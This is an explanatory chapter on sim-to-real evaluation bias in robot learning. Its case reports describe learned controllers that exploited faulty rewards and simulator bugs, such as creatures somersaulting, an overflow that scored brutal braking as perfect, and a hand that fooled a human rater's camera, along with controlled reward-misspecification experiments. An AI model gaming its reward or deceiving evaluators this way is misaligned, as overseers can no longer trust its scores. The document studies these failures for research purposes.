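Domain randomisation means training a policy across many versions of a simulator whose physical parameters vary at random. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists mass, friction, motor strength, sensor noise and delays among the usual choices. For a device that balances a ball on a tilting plate, Muratore and colleagues varied the ball's mass and radius, the gear ratio, the friction and gravity. They also delayed the motor commands by up to 60 milliseconds.

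Adding simulators can't increase the bias on average. Leaving out each simulator in turn from a sample of n + 1 gives n + 1 overlapping groups of n. A policy's average over the full sample equals the mean of its averages over these groups. The best score on the full sample comes from a single policy, which may not be the best for every group, so that score is no higher than the mean of the groups' best scores. Each group is itself a random sample of n simulators, so the expected best score for n + 1 is no higher than for n. Since the value of θ* doesn't change, the bias shrinks or stays the same.

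For the robot with two gaits, the average results are:

| Floors sampled | Recorded score | Bias | True value of chosen gait | Its overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 20.0 | 55.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 57.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 66.3 | 6.3 | 56.9 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 62.4 | 2.4 | 58.3 | 4.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the score overstating the chosen gait's true value by less. The true value rises by only about three points, and it dips slightly between two floors and four.

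Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person in a catapult who has landed on either Mars or Venus, with a 70% chance of Venus, and wants to be thrown as low as possible. The person can control only how far the spring is stretched. The planets differ in gravity, and their catapults differ in stiffness and in the setting that gives no throw. When the planet is sampled 30 times, the bias is about 0.91 metres.

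With the paper's parameter values, the best possible setting gives the passenger an average height of about 30.1 metres. The setting that looks best on 30 samples appears to give about 29.2 metres but really gives about 31.1, so the samples overestimate its performance by about 1.8 metres, twice the bias. With a single sample, the passenger would choose the setting for the one sampled planet, expect no throw and fly about 64 metres on average.

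The catapult has an exact solution, but for a real robot nobody knows the value of the best policy over all simulators, so Muratore and colleagues estimate how far a trained policy falls short of it. They start 20 reference policies from the policy under test, train each on a fresh sample of simulators, and measure how much better each does than the original policy on that sample. Training stops when an upper confidence bound on this difference falls below a threshold. Most policies trained with randomisation also worked on the real machines. The estimate takes a lot of computation, and it can be too low if training fails to find good reference policies.

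### Faults that every sampled simulator shares

The theorem requires the real machine to be drawn from the same distribution as the simulators. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this for a physical system. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) gives the same warning about the ranges engineers choose. If the real friction lies outside the range, the score may be badly wrong even if the bias within the range is close to zero. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* predicts a benefit when the real system falls within or near the trained variations, which is a slightly more optimistic view.

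Data from the real machine can help set the range over which simulator parameters are randomized. *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020), for example, adjusts the parameter distribution using the returns that policies earn on the real system.

Better parameter ranges can't repair faults in the simulator's equations. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish wrong parameter values from wrong models. One of their examples of a modelling error is omitting the battery, as most simulators do. When a robot accelerates hard, the battery's voltage drops, and the motors deliver less torque just when the policy commands the most. Giving the robot weaker motors for a whole episode doesn't reproduce a weakness that appears only under load. Similarly, if a faulty collision rule lets a gripper sink two millimetres into a cup and hold it too firmly, varying the cup's weight leaves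 the fault in every version of the simulator.

Suppose the error in the earlier selection example, which has a standard deviation of 10, is the sum of two independent parts. Uncertain parameters contribute a standard deviation of 6, and faults common to all versions of the simulator contribute 8 (the variances add: 36 + 64 = 100). Averaging over 36 sampled simulators reduces the parameter part from 6 to 1. The highest-scoring of 100 policies then scores about 70 instead of 75, although it is still worth 50. Sampling more simulators would never bring the score below 70.

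Even when the randomisation range includes the real system, the policy may perform poorly. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained policies to swing up a pendulum of unknown mass and length, with a second simulator standing in for the real one. Randomising over a wide range that contained the true values gave an average return of −749, about the same as the −771 from training on a wrong guess. Measuring the pendulum first and training on the estimated values raised the average return to −337. Their explanation is that a policy trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one, although they note that the widest ranges may also have needed longer training.

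*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) reaches a more favourable conclusion in theory. If the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly, the ideal policy from domain randomisation loses little compared with the best policy for the real system, and its loss per step tends to zero as episodes get longer. This is because the ideal policy can identify the system from what happens early in an episode and use that information for the rest of it. The theorem also assumes that training finds the ideal policy and that one of the simulators matches reality. Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum also met the matching assumption, and they expect randomisation to be more useful where friction, backlash, delays or contacts make an exact match impossible.

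### Why the simulator cannot reveal its own faults

Suppose a company installs the cup-placing arm at two shelves, one coated with rubber and the other varnished. The team's simulator has only one kind of shelf, which happens to behave like rubber. The policy correctly places 70 of 100 cups in simulation, 70 of 100 on the real rubber shelf, and 40 of 100 on the real varnished shelf.

Before trying either shelf, the team can use the simulator to compute an average, a confidence interval, a success rate from new starting positions, or the effect of a heavier cup. Every such result depends only on the policy, the simulator and the random seeds, which are the same for both shelves. A rule based on these results that approves the policy for the rubber shelf will therefore approve it for the varnished one. Any estimate of the success rate will also be the same for both shelves, and because the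 true rates are 30 points apart, it must be wrong by at least 15 points for one of them. The same holds for any two real systems that a team represents with the same simulator. A better statistical method can't help, because the simulator contains no information about which system is real.

Held-out tests are weaker in a simulator than elsewhere in machine learning because the held-out scenes come from the same simulator as the training scenes. Held-out photographs can show that an image classifier has memorised its training set, because they come from the world in which the classifier will work. Held-out simulated scenes can expose a policy that has fitted particular starting positions, as they did on CALVIN, but every new scene has the same shelf. Testing on held-out friction values and delays checks a policy only against variations that the engineer has thought of.

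Selection makes the problem worse because it favours policies that gain from the fault. Suppose one policy places 65 cups both in simulation and on the varnished shelf, while another slides its cups into place on the supposed rubber and places 80 in simulation but 30 on the varnished shelf. A team that sees only the simulated scores will choose the second policy, and every rerun in the simulator will appear to confirm that choice. In Habitat, a simulator of building interiors, navigation policies learned to slide along walls in a way that real robots could not. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a more extreme failure, in which policies fell in at most 0.2% of episodes in the simulators they were trained in and in all 80 episodes in a physics engine.

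Smith and Winkler's correction has the same problem, because it requires knowing the size of the simulator's error. A team can measure the spread of its policies' simulated scores, but that spread combines real differences in skill with errors. If the standard deviation is 14, the right correction could be half of the winner's lead (if skill and error contribute equally), none of it (if the spread is all skill) or all of it (if the spread is all error).

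Deliberately searching for the most overrated policy also requires real data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proves that this search is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. Measuring that error requires knowing what the real system would have done.

### What tests inside a simulator can still catch

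A reward gap is visible in simulation, as it was with the cups that the gripper never released. A second measure, or a person watching the recordings, reveals part of the task that the reward formula left out. This works only for failures that someone thinks to measure or notices.

General facts about physics can expose some simulator faults. With its motors off, a robot on level ground should not speed up, and no object should gain more energy than the motors and gravity supply. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the can left its basket at 22 metres per second, fast enough to rise about 25 metres. An automatic energy check would have flagged this. *Verification and Validation of Simulation Models* (Sargent, 2005) describes similar tests for simulations in general. One is to set an extreme condition for which the correct result is obvious. For example, a simulated factory with no parts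 in process should usually produce nothing.

These tests are consistent with the argument about the two shelves. The team knows from outside the simulator that energy is conserved, and this applies equally to rubber and varnish. Checking for it can rule out a simulator that matches no possible shelf, but it can't show which possible shelf the company owns, because a friction coefficient of 0.8 violates no law of physics even when the true value is 0.4.

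Engineers have long distinguished these two kinds of question. NAFEMS's *Verification and Validation*, a guide from an association for engineering simulation, describes verification as checking whether the software solved the equations correctly, and validation as checking whether the equations were the right ones to solve. A team can do much of the verification without a robot. For example, it can halve the simulator's time step and run the policy again. If the score collapses, the policy probably depended on numerical error. But NAFEMS defines validation as agreement with physical evidence.

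A second simulator can also reveal faults when its results differ from those of the first. *E2E-Fly* (2026) describes a system that trains drones in one simulator, VisFly, and tests them in another, AirSim, to find simulator-specific biases before real flight. If a policy flies well in one and crashes in the other, at least one simulator must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy because the two may share a simplification. If each simulator represents two different real systems identically, testing in both cannot distinguish those systems.

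*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li et al., 2026) found such a shared blind spot in simulators of smart homes, where AI agents control lights and other devices. One simulator passed all 240 trials in which a program switched a lamp and checked the result, often within a fraction of a second. A camera showed that in 42 of them the lamp had not yet changed when the program checked it. The study also ran 160 of the trials through a second simulator. Its time resolution was too coarse to assess 40 of these, but it passed the other 120, including 21 in which the camera had recorded failures. Lamps are much simpler than robots, so we can infer little about robotics from the failure rate, but the result does show that two simulators can agree on every trial they both assess and still miss the same failures.

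A modest number of real trials can supply the missing information. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy in many simulated scenes and repeat a random selection of them on the real robot. Their estimate is:

real success rate ≈ (average simulated result over all scenes) + (average of real minus simulated result over the repeated scenes)

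Suppose the cup policy succeeds in 700 of 1,000 simulated scenes, and the team repeats 50 of them on the varnished shelf. If it succeeded in 35 of those 50 in simulation and 20 on the shelf, the correction is −30 points and the estimate is 40%. For the rubber shelf, the correction would be close to zero. Only the correction differs between the shelves, and it comes entirely from the real trials.

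In their experiments, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials for a similarly precise estimate when they also used the simulator. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts the outcome in each scene, and it disappears when the predictions are poor. The estimate is also for one fixed policy. If a team corrects the scores of 100 policies in this way and picks the highest, it will tend to pick a policy whose remaining error inflates its score, so that policy will need a fresh set of real trials.

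## Case reports from robotics and control

Theory shows that an imperfect reward or simulator can inflate a score, and case reports describe what controllers did when this happened in real research. Most of the reports below come from two collections. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) contains 32 accounts of surprising results, and the scientists who obtained them are co-authors. A sequel by Dharna and colleagues (2026) contains 26 accounts and covers machine learning as a whole.

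Many of the older cases used an evolutionary algorithm instead of reinforcement learning. An evolutionary algorithm scores a population of candidates, copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats. Its scoring formula, the fitness function, does the same job as a reward function. In some of these experiments the algorithm could change the robot's body as well as its controller, which allowed exploits that are impossible when the body is fixed.

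### Faulty rewards

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, each with a small neural network that set the torque at its joints. He wanted them to move across land, so he scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, he hoped for limbs or a snake-like motion. Instead, the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to travel further. When a ten-metre pole topples about its foot, its midpoint moves five metres sideways, which is an average speed of half a metre per second over ten seconds. A pole twice as tall scores twice as much. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began, so that a fall at the start added nothing to its score.

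Peter Krcah later ran into the same problem twice while breeding creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some runs produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then scored the height above the ground reached by the block that started lowest, so that a motionless tower would score nothing.

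Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times higher. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked its foot off the ground, toppled head first, and swung the foot high into the air as it fell, without jumping. The second formula had closed the loophole in the first, but it still didn't require the whole body to leave the ground. Scoring the height of the body's lowest point at every moment, whichever block that was, would have come closer to measuring a jump. Lehman and colleagues do not record what Krcah tried next.

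In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm with six joints and three fingers to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Rewarding only the finished stack produced no learning, so they added rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it.

In one version, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues explain that the formula calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise by turning the brick upside down. They suggest that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues show the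 flip in a video but do not say how they noticed it or what they changed. Their published formula gives the grasping reward when the brick is at least three centimetres above the table, which they say is possible only if the arm is holding it.

They mention two more failures from the same project. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because the grasping reward would have stopped before the stacking reward began. The second may not have been reward hacking. The published formula gives between 0.25 and 0.5 per step for holding the brick, depending on how close it is to the stacking position, and 1 per step once it is stacked. Holding the brick for all 150 steps of an episode therefore gives at most 75, while keeping it stacked for the last 100 steps gives at least 100.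 If the earlier formula used similar values, stacking gave more total reward than holding, and training failed to get past the temporary drop in reward between them. Jueng's program failed in the same way when the pit was worth +5.

After these repairs, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 simulated trials. The team also found that they could drop the intermediate rewards if they started training episodes partway through successful runs by an earlier policy. The arm was then often close to finishing, so a reward for the completed stack was enough.

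Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Under an early reward for progress, the bicycle circled near its starting point and never reached the goal, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that faced the goal. This reward had the same fault as the one in the four-position example, and the same repair applies.

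A designer can also have a person judge the behavior instead of writing a reward formula. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object. From time to time, a person chose which of two short clips came closer to the goal, and the system inferred a reward function from these choices. The person saw the scene from only one viewpoint, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be grasping it. Dharna and colleagues report that the team solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

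Krcah discovered the somersaults by watching recordings, but this case shows that watching is not always reliable. The person watching the hand also supplied the reward, so training favoured whatever looked right on that person's screen. An auditor who only watches afterwards is harder to fool because the policy has not trained on the auditor's judgements, but a single camera angle can still hide a missing grip.

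### Faulty simulators

Sims also tried to evolve swimmers. His simulator calculated motion in short time steps using Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant during each step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors built up when something moved fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated error drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

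A weight on a spring shows why fast twitching worked. A real spring would add no energy, but the simplest form of Euler's method multiplies the weight's energy by 1 + (ωΔt)² at every step, where Δt is the length of the step and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. With steps of one millisecond, a weight that swings once a second gains about 4% in energy each second, while the energy of one that swings ten times a second grows about fiftyfold each second.

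When Sims later evolved creatures to jump, they exploited a separate bug in the collision code. If two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the simulator threw it into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, the creatures that evolved moved in ways that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the time step according to the number of cells, assuming that robots with fewer cells would be more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them long time steps. A cell falling at one metre per second can sink a millimetre into the floor during a one-millisecond step and a centimetre during a ten-millisecond step. The simulator then pushed the sunken cells back out, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The team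 increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and changed the rule for the time step. Rerunning the best robots with a shorter time step, one of the verification tests described earlier, would probably have exposed the fault.

The most complete account of a simulator fault in Lehman and colleagues' collection is Robert Feldt's, from 1997. Feldt was evolving software to stop aircraft as they land on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the braking pressure on the drums as the aircraft slows. Too little pressure does not stop the aircraft in time, while too much creates forces that can damage the aircraft, the hook or the cable, or injure the pilot. The score therefore depended on keeping these forces low.

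Feldt expected the problem to take many generations. Instead, nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, and they seemed to work even for heavy bombers. He suspected a mistake but found none in the evolutionary algorithm, which left the physics simulator as the remaining possible source.

The fault was in how the simulator calculated the force when the hook caught the cable. Computers often store a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number that is too large can roll over to zero. A 16-bit memory cell, for instance, holds whole numbers up to 65,535, and adding one more takes it back to zero. The evolved programs braked so hard that the force overflowed in this way, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Zero force meant no strain on the cable and no sudden deceleration for the pilot, so the landing received a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same program would have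 applied an enormous force to the aircraft.

The inflated score came from the gap between the simulator and the real system, not from Feldt's objective. A real system that stopped a bomber with so little stress would have been what he wanted. The fault was also hard to find by ordinary testing. Moderate braking never caused the overflow, so a check of the simulator against typical landings could have shown good agreement. The search found the small region where the simulator was badly wrong because scores were highest there.

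An automatic check based on general physics could have caught it. An aircraft that touches down at 60 metres per second and stops within 100 metres must decelerate at an average of 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity, so a record that shows such a stop with no force on the cable is physically inconsistent. Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good and came too early. If the programs had taken as long as he expected and scored only fairly well, he would have had much less reason to look. Lehman and colleagues do not describe how he fixed the problem, but they say the episode led him to propose using evolution to test software.

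Competition between two learned policies can expose one fault after another. In a 2020 paper, Bowen Baker and colleagues had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek among movable boxes, ramps and walls. One team earned reward for staying hidden and the other for finding the hiders. In an early version, the playing area had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and kept running away behind it. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it.

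Both teams then developed the kinds of strategies the researchers wanted, such as blocking doorways with boxes and climbing over walls on ramps. With further training, the seekers began to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the hiders' shelter. They could do this because agents could apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. In reality, a person who stands on a box and pulls it forwards also pushes it backwards with their feet, so it does not move. The hiders pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that made the physics engine let the ramps through the wall, so the seekers had none to climb. Dharna and colleagues report a fix for the endless running, but none for the surfing or the lost ramps. They also include a policy for the video game Doom that exploited errors in a learned simulator.

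Their account of a sliding humanoid is harder to classify. The standard task is to make a simulated humanoid walk forwards as fast as possible, and the run usually ends if its torso drops below a set height. This cut-off saves computing time and helps learning. Without it, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then fell would thrash on the ground, and the poor reward from the thrashing would count against the good steps before it.

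Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the cut-off to find as many different gaits as possible. They sorted the gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed that this share could not be zero for both feet. Without the cut-off, the humanoid fell over immediately and pushed itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground. An earlier search for varied gaits had a similar result with a simulated six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The researchers understood what had happened only when they watched the video.

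Dharna and colleagues list the humanoid among the faulty environments, although its physics may have been sound. A reward for speed does not require the robot to walk, but the cut-off had partly enforced walking. If the aim is to walk, the points the robot earns by sliding are therefore part of the reward gap. For Batra and colleagues, who wanted variety, the slide was a success. For engineers, the case shows that a setting introduced to speed up training can also keep a reward formula from going wrong.

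### Faulty rewards on real hardware

Testing on a physical machine removes the simulator gap but does not correct the reward. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell demonstrated this by accident in 2002, when they used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. The algorithm set switches on a real circuit board, and the score was based on the board's output. The researchers had left out capacitors, which normally set an oscillator's timing, to encourage an unusual design. The score rewarded any measurable signal, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm.

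One circuit earned an almost perfect score, but when the researchers connected an oscilloscope, they saw that the frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was working as a radio receiver instead of oscillating. It used the metal tracks of the board as an antenna and amplified signals from nearby computers. The scoring system sampled the output for only two milliseconds, long enough for 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to pass.

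No simulator was involved, so the false score came entirely from the reward gap. The test conditions also contributed, since the circuit would have lost its signal in a room without computers. Lehman and colleagues describe another evolved circuit, by Adrian Thompson, that did its job perfectly but depended on the laboratory's temperature and on quirks of one chip. Success on one piece of hardware in one room may therefore not carry over to other hardware or other rooms.

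In a more recent case, researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils of a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center had doubted was possible. It did so partly by using coils intended for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again because it might break the machine. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully.

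A trial on the reactor confirmed the score because the plasma was stable. The people watching noticed the unwanted strain because they knew what each coil was for, knowledge that the training objective did not include. Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, said in an interview that a human designer would have avoided those coils as a matter of course.

### How the exploits came to light

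This kind of failure is rarely visible in the learning curve, a plot of reward during training. For example, the reward rose when the StarCraft agents described earlier ran out of bounds and the game's built-in AI fought for them. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, recalls that the team thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents were doing. This was one of their first experiments, and they had added no rewards for intermediate progress, so faulty reward shaping can't have been the cause.

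Some cases reported in less detail follow the same pattern. Three are from video games, where a policy controls a vehicle or character much as it would control a robot.

| Case | Intended task | What happened | How it came to light | Repair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat in CoastRunners | Finish the race; the reward was the game score | The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20% more than human players on average | Not stated | Not stated | Dharna and colleagues |
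| StarCraft units fighting enemies with shields | Defeat the enemy; damage to health or shields earned reward | The units let the shields recover so that they could damage them again | Not stated | Developers patched the exploit | Dharna and colleagues |
| Robots in the game NERO | Find a way around walls | The robots wiggled in a way that carried them up and over the walls | Not stated | Developers worked around a bug in the game engine | Lehman and colleagues |
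| Simulated OSCAR-6 arm | Reach a point in mid-air | A bug had disabled the main motor, so the arm whipped its elbow round to turn the whole robot | Training took five times as long as before, and the researchers watched the arm | Not stated | Lehman and colleagues |

Unlike in the other cases, the bug in the OSCAR-6 arm experiment made the task harder, and the arm still did what the researchers had asked. It was also the only case in which a metric got worse. In most of the others, the score was rising or already high, and someone found the problem by watching the behaviour or measuring it another way. Krcah and Feldt could suspect a problem from the score itself, but only because it was implausibly good.

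Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly. The cases support this advice for faults that are easy to see, such as a creature that somersaults when it should jump. Looking does not reveal that a robot's gait depends on slightly too much friction in the simulator, because the robot appears to walk well.

### What the collections can show

Lehman and colleagues gathered their accounts by writing to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and chose 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues advertised publicly and also approached people they thought had a good story. Of their 26 accounts, 16 are new and 10 come from papers, interviews and online posts. They do not say how many submissions they received.

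One well-documented first-hand account is enough to prove that a controller can earn an excellent score by reward hacking, and the collections contain many, from different laboratories and across three decades. Evolution and reinforcement learning both produced robots that moved quickly without using their feet, so the problem does not depend on one training method.

The accounts vary in quality. Sims's experiments were 24 years old when the first collection appeared. Of the cases discussed here from Dharna and colleagues, the humanoid and StarCraft cases are newly documented, while those of the grasping hand, the hide-and-seek game, the radio and the tokamak come largely from material that was already public. Many reports omit how the researchers found or fixed the problem, the details an engineer would most want.

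None of these totals measures how common the failures are. The editors chose 32 of the 90 submissions (36%), but nobody knows how many experiments the submissions came from. If there were 1,000 experiments, about 9% led to a submission, and if there were 100,000, fewer than 0.1% did. Both collections also include welcome surprises alongside failures, such as new strategies in the board game Go, and only about six of the 26 accounts in the later one involve robots, simulated bodies or physical devices. Adding up different lists does not help, because they overlap. For example, the list of around 60 examples that Krakovna and colleagues had compiled by 2020 drew on existing lists.

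Lehman and colleagues conclude from the number and variety of their accounts that such surprises are common, and Dharna and colleagues likewise call creativity and mischief the rule for AI agents. Many experienced researchers probably have a story like these, but it may be one story from hundreds of experiments, and people with nothing to report had no reason to reply. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would at least include those people.

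Two opposite biases affect which exploits get published. Many go unreported because, as Lehman and colleagues explain, researchers tend to see them as obstacles, surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, and papers by convention describe only the final, successful experiments. Exploits that nobody noticed are also missing. Editors who ask for surprising stories, however, receive the most spectacular ones. A success checker that credits a robot for holding a cup over a shelf is much less entertaining than a creature that somersaults, but it may well be more typical.

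The cases also provide little evidence about the size of the inflation. A few give a number, such as Krcah's nearly tenfold increase, but none of the reports compares the same policy's proxy score, its true result in simulation and its result on a real machine, so we can't divide an inflated score into its reward gap and simulator gap. The cases don't show that published scores are inflated either, because in most of them the researchers caught the exploit during development. For example, Popov and colleagues' 95.5% comes from the policy they trained after correcting the reward.

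### Useful debugging or a false assumption

Lehman and colleagues see a benefit in exploits of simulator faults, which they call "unintended debugging". Researchers are often unaware of a bug until a controller exploits it, and can then fix it before it spoils later work. For example, Sims's creatures evolved realistic ways of moving after he fixed the simulator. Feldt turned this into a method for finding bugs deliberately.

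Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are relevant to real-world machines, even though the real world has none. They describe the underlying problem as "a failure of abstraction," in which the designer assumes something false about the environment and the controller exploits the gap between that assumption and reality. In their example, the designers of a system that directs road traffic assume that the routing software has no security flaws, but the system finds one.

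The same simulator flaw can be both a bug and a false assumption, but the two descriptions suggest different attitudes to the repaired simulator. If the flaw was a bug, the simulator is now better and work can continue. If it was a false assumption, fixing it doesn't show how many others remain. William Punch and a group of physicists encountered this problem when they used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model had failed to forbid. They corrected the model and ran the search again, but the new results broke a different law of physics, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

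The cases favour Krakovna and colleagues' interpretation. Feldt's overflow was a programming error, but Sims's use of Euler's method and the soft robots' rule for choosing a time step were reasonable approximations for the movements their designers had in mind. The search left that range because the scores were higher outside it. The radio receiver appeared in an experiment that had no simulator to debug. Unintended debugging also works only on faults whose effects are odd enough for a person to notice.

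Krakovna and colleagues add that a better training algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. The hide-and-seek agents began to surf on boxes only after a long series of legitimate strategies, so a team that had stopped training earlier would have missed that flaw in the simulator. A team that trains for longer, or with a stronger algorithm, therefore has to inspect the behaviour again even if it has changed neither the reward nor the simulator.

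## Controlled experiments with deliberately faulty rewards

A case report can show that a controller exploited its reward, but not how the same controller would have behaved under a better one. Experimenters can find out by making the reward faulty on purpose. They write one formula for the proxy reward and another for the true objective, train a policy on the proxy alone, and score its behaviour by both. Then they repeat the training with only one thing changed, such as the reward or the size of the policy's neural network. If the results differ by more than random seeds would explain, the change caused the difference. Both scores come from the same simulated runs, so any difference between them on a common scale is reward gap.

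### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) set the pattern for these experiments. It defines nine faulty proxy rewards across four simulated environments. In the traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic simulator, it sees test results each day and raises, lowers or keeps the current level of social-distancing rules on a five-level scale. In the glucose simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In Riverraid, an Atari game, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

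Pan and colleagues sort faulty proxy rewards into three kinds. Suppose a city wants short commutes and little acceleration, because acceleration burns fuel. A proxy with the wrong weights includes both aims but penalises acceleration too lightly. A proxy with the wrong concept replaces one aim with something that sounds similar, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing in too few places. If the city monitors speed only on its highways, the policy can push congestion onto local streets.

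The table shows what happened to the true reward as the policy's network grew.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind of fault | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
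| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too lightly | Weights | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses medical risk in place of cost | Concept | Yes | No |

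The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies: one of the four with wrong weights, three of the four with the wrong concept, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine proxies are too few to conclude that wrong weights are safer than the other errors. The experimenters also chose how wrong to make each weight, which could be anything from slightly off to off by a factor of a thousand.

### The car that stops on the ramp

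The best-known of the nine proxies, the source of the traffic example in *Correlated Proxies*, rewards average speed on a stretch of highway where cars join from a ramp. Policies with small networks learned to merge the controlled car, which slowed the traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the highway cars did not have to make room for it.

An invented example shows why the two measures disagree. Twenty cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 18 metres per second and each trip takes about 56 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 20 metres per second, and the proxy, average speed over all 21 cars, rises to about 19. The highway trips now take only 50 seconds each, but once the stopped car has waited about 167 seconds, the cars' total time on the road is higher than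 if it had merged, and it keeps growing for as long as the simulation runs.

The exploit works only because the highway cars greatly outnumber the car on the ramp. With four cars on the highway, stopping the car on the ramp would lower the average speed to 16 metres per second, and merging would be better by both measures. A designer who tested this reward on a quiet road would not notice the flaw.

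### What more capable policies do

Pan and colleagues varied their networks' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, where the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. The researchers call these drops phase transitions. Results from smaller networks showed little sign of the drops, so a team extrapolating from them would have expected the larger policy to be safe.

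Larger networks do not always make better policies, so Pan and colleagues also varied three other things, each in one environment:

- **Training time.** In Riverraid, under a proxy that penalised jerky movement too lightly, both rewards rose at first, and then the true reward fell as training continued. This is the rise and fall that Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically. The proxy appears to be one that did no harm when only network size varied, so a verdict of "harmless" can depend on what the experimenter changes.
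- **Precision of actions.** In the traffic simulator, they rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward.
- **Quality of observations.** In the epidemic simulator, more testing gave the policy better information. The proxy reward stayed similar and the true reward fell slightly.

The proxy reward barely changed in the traffic and epidemic tests, so these tests are weaker evidence that better optimisation of the proxy caused the loss.

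Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded long survival and little shooting, while the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks shot less but flew better, and they gained points by passing more checkpoints. Some policies also found a bug that nobody had planted, which held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running. A stationary plane survives without shooting, so these policies earned a high proxy reward.

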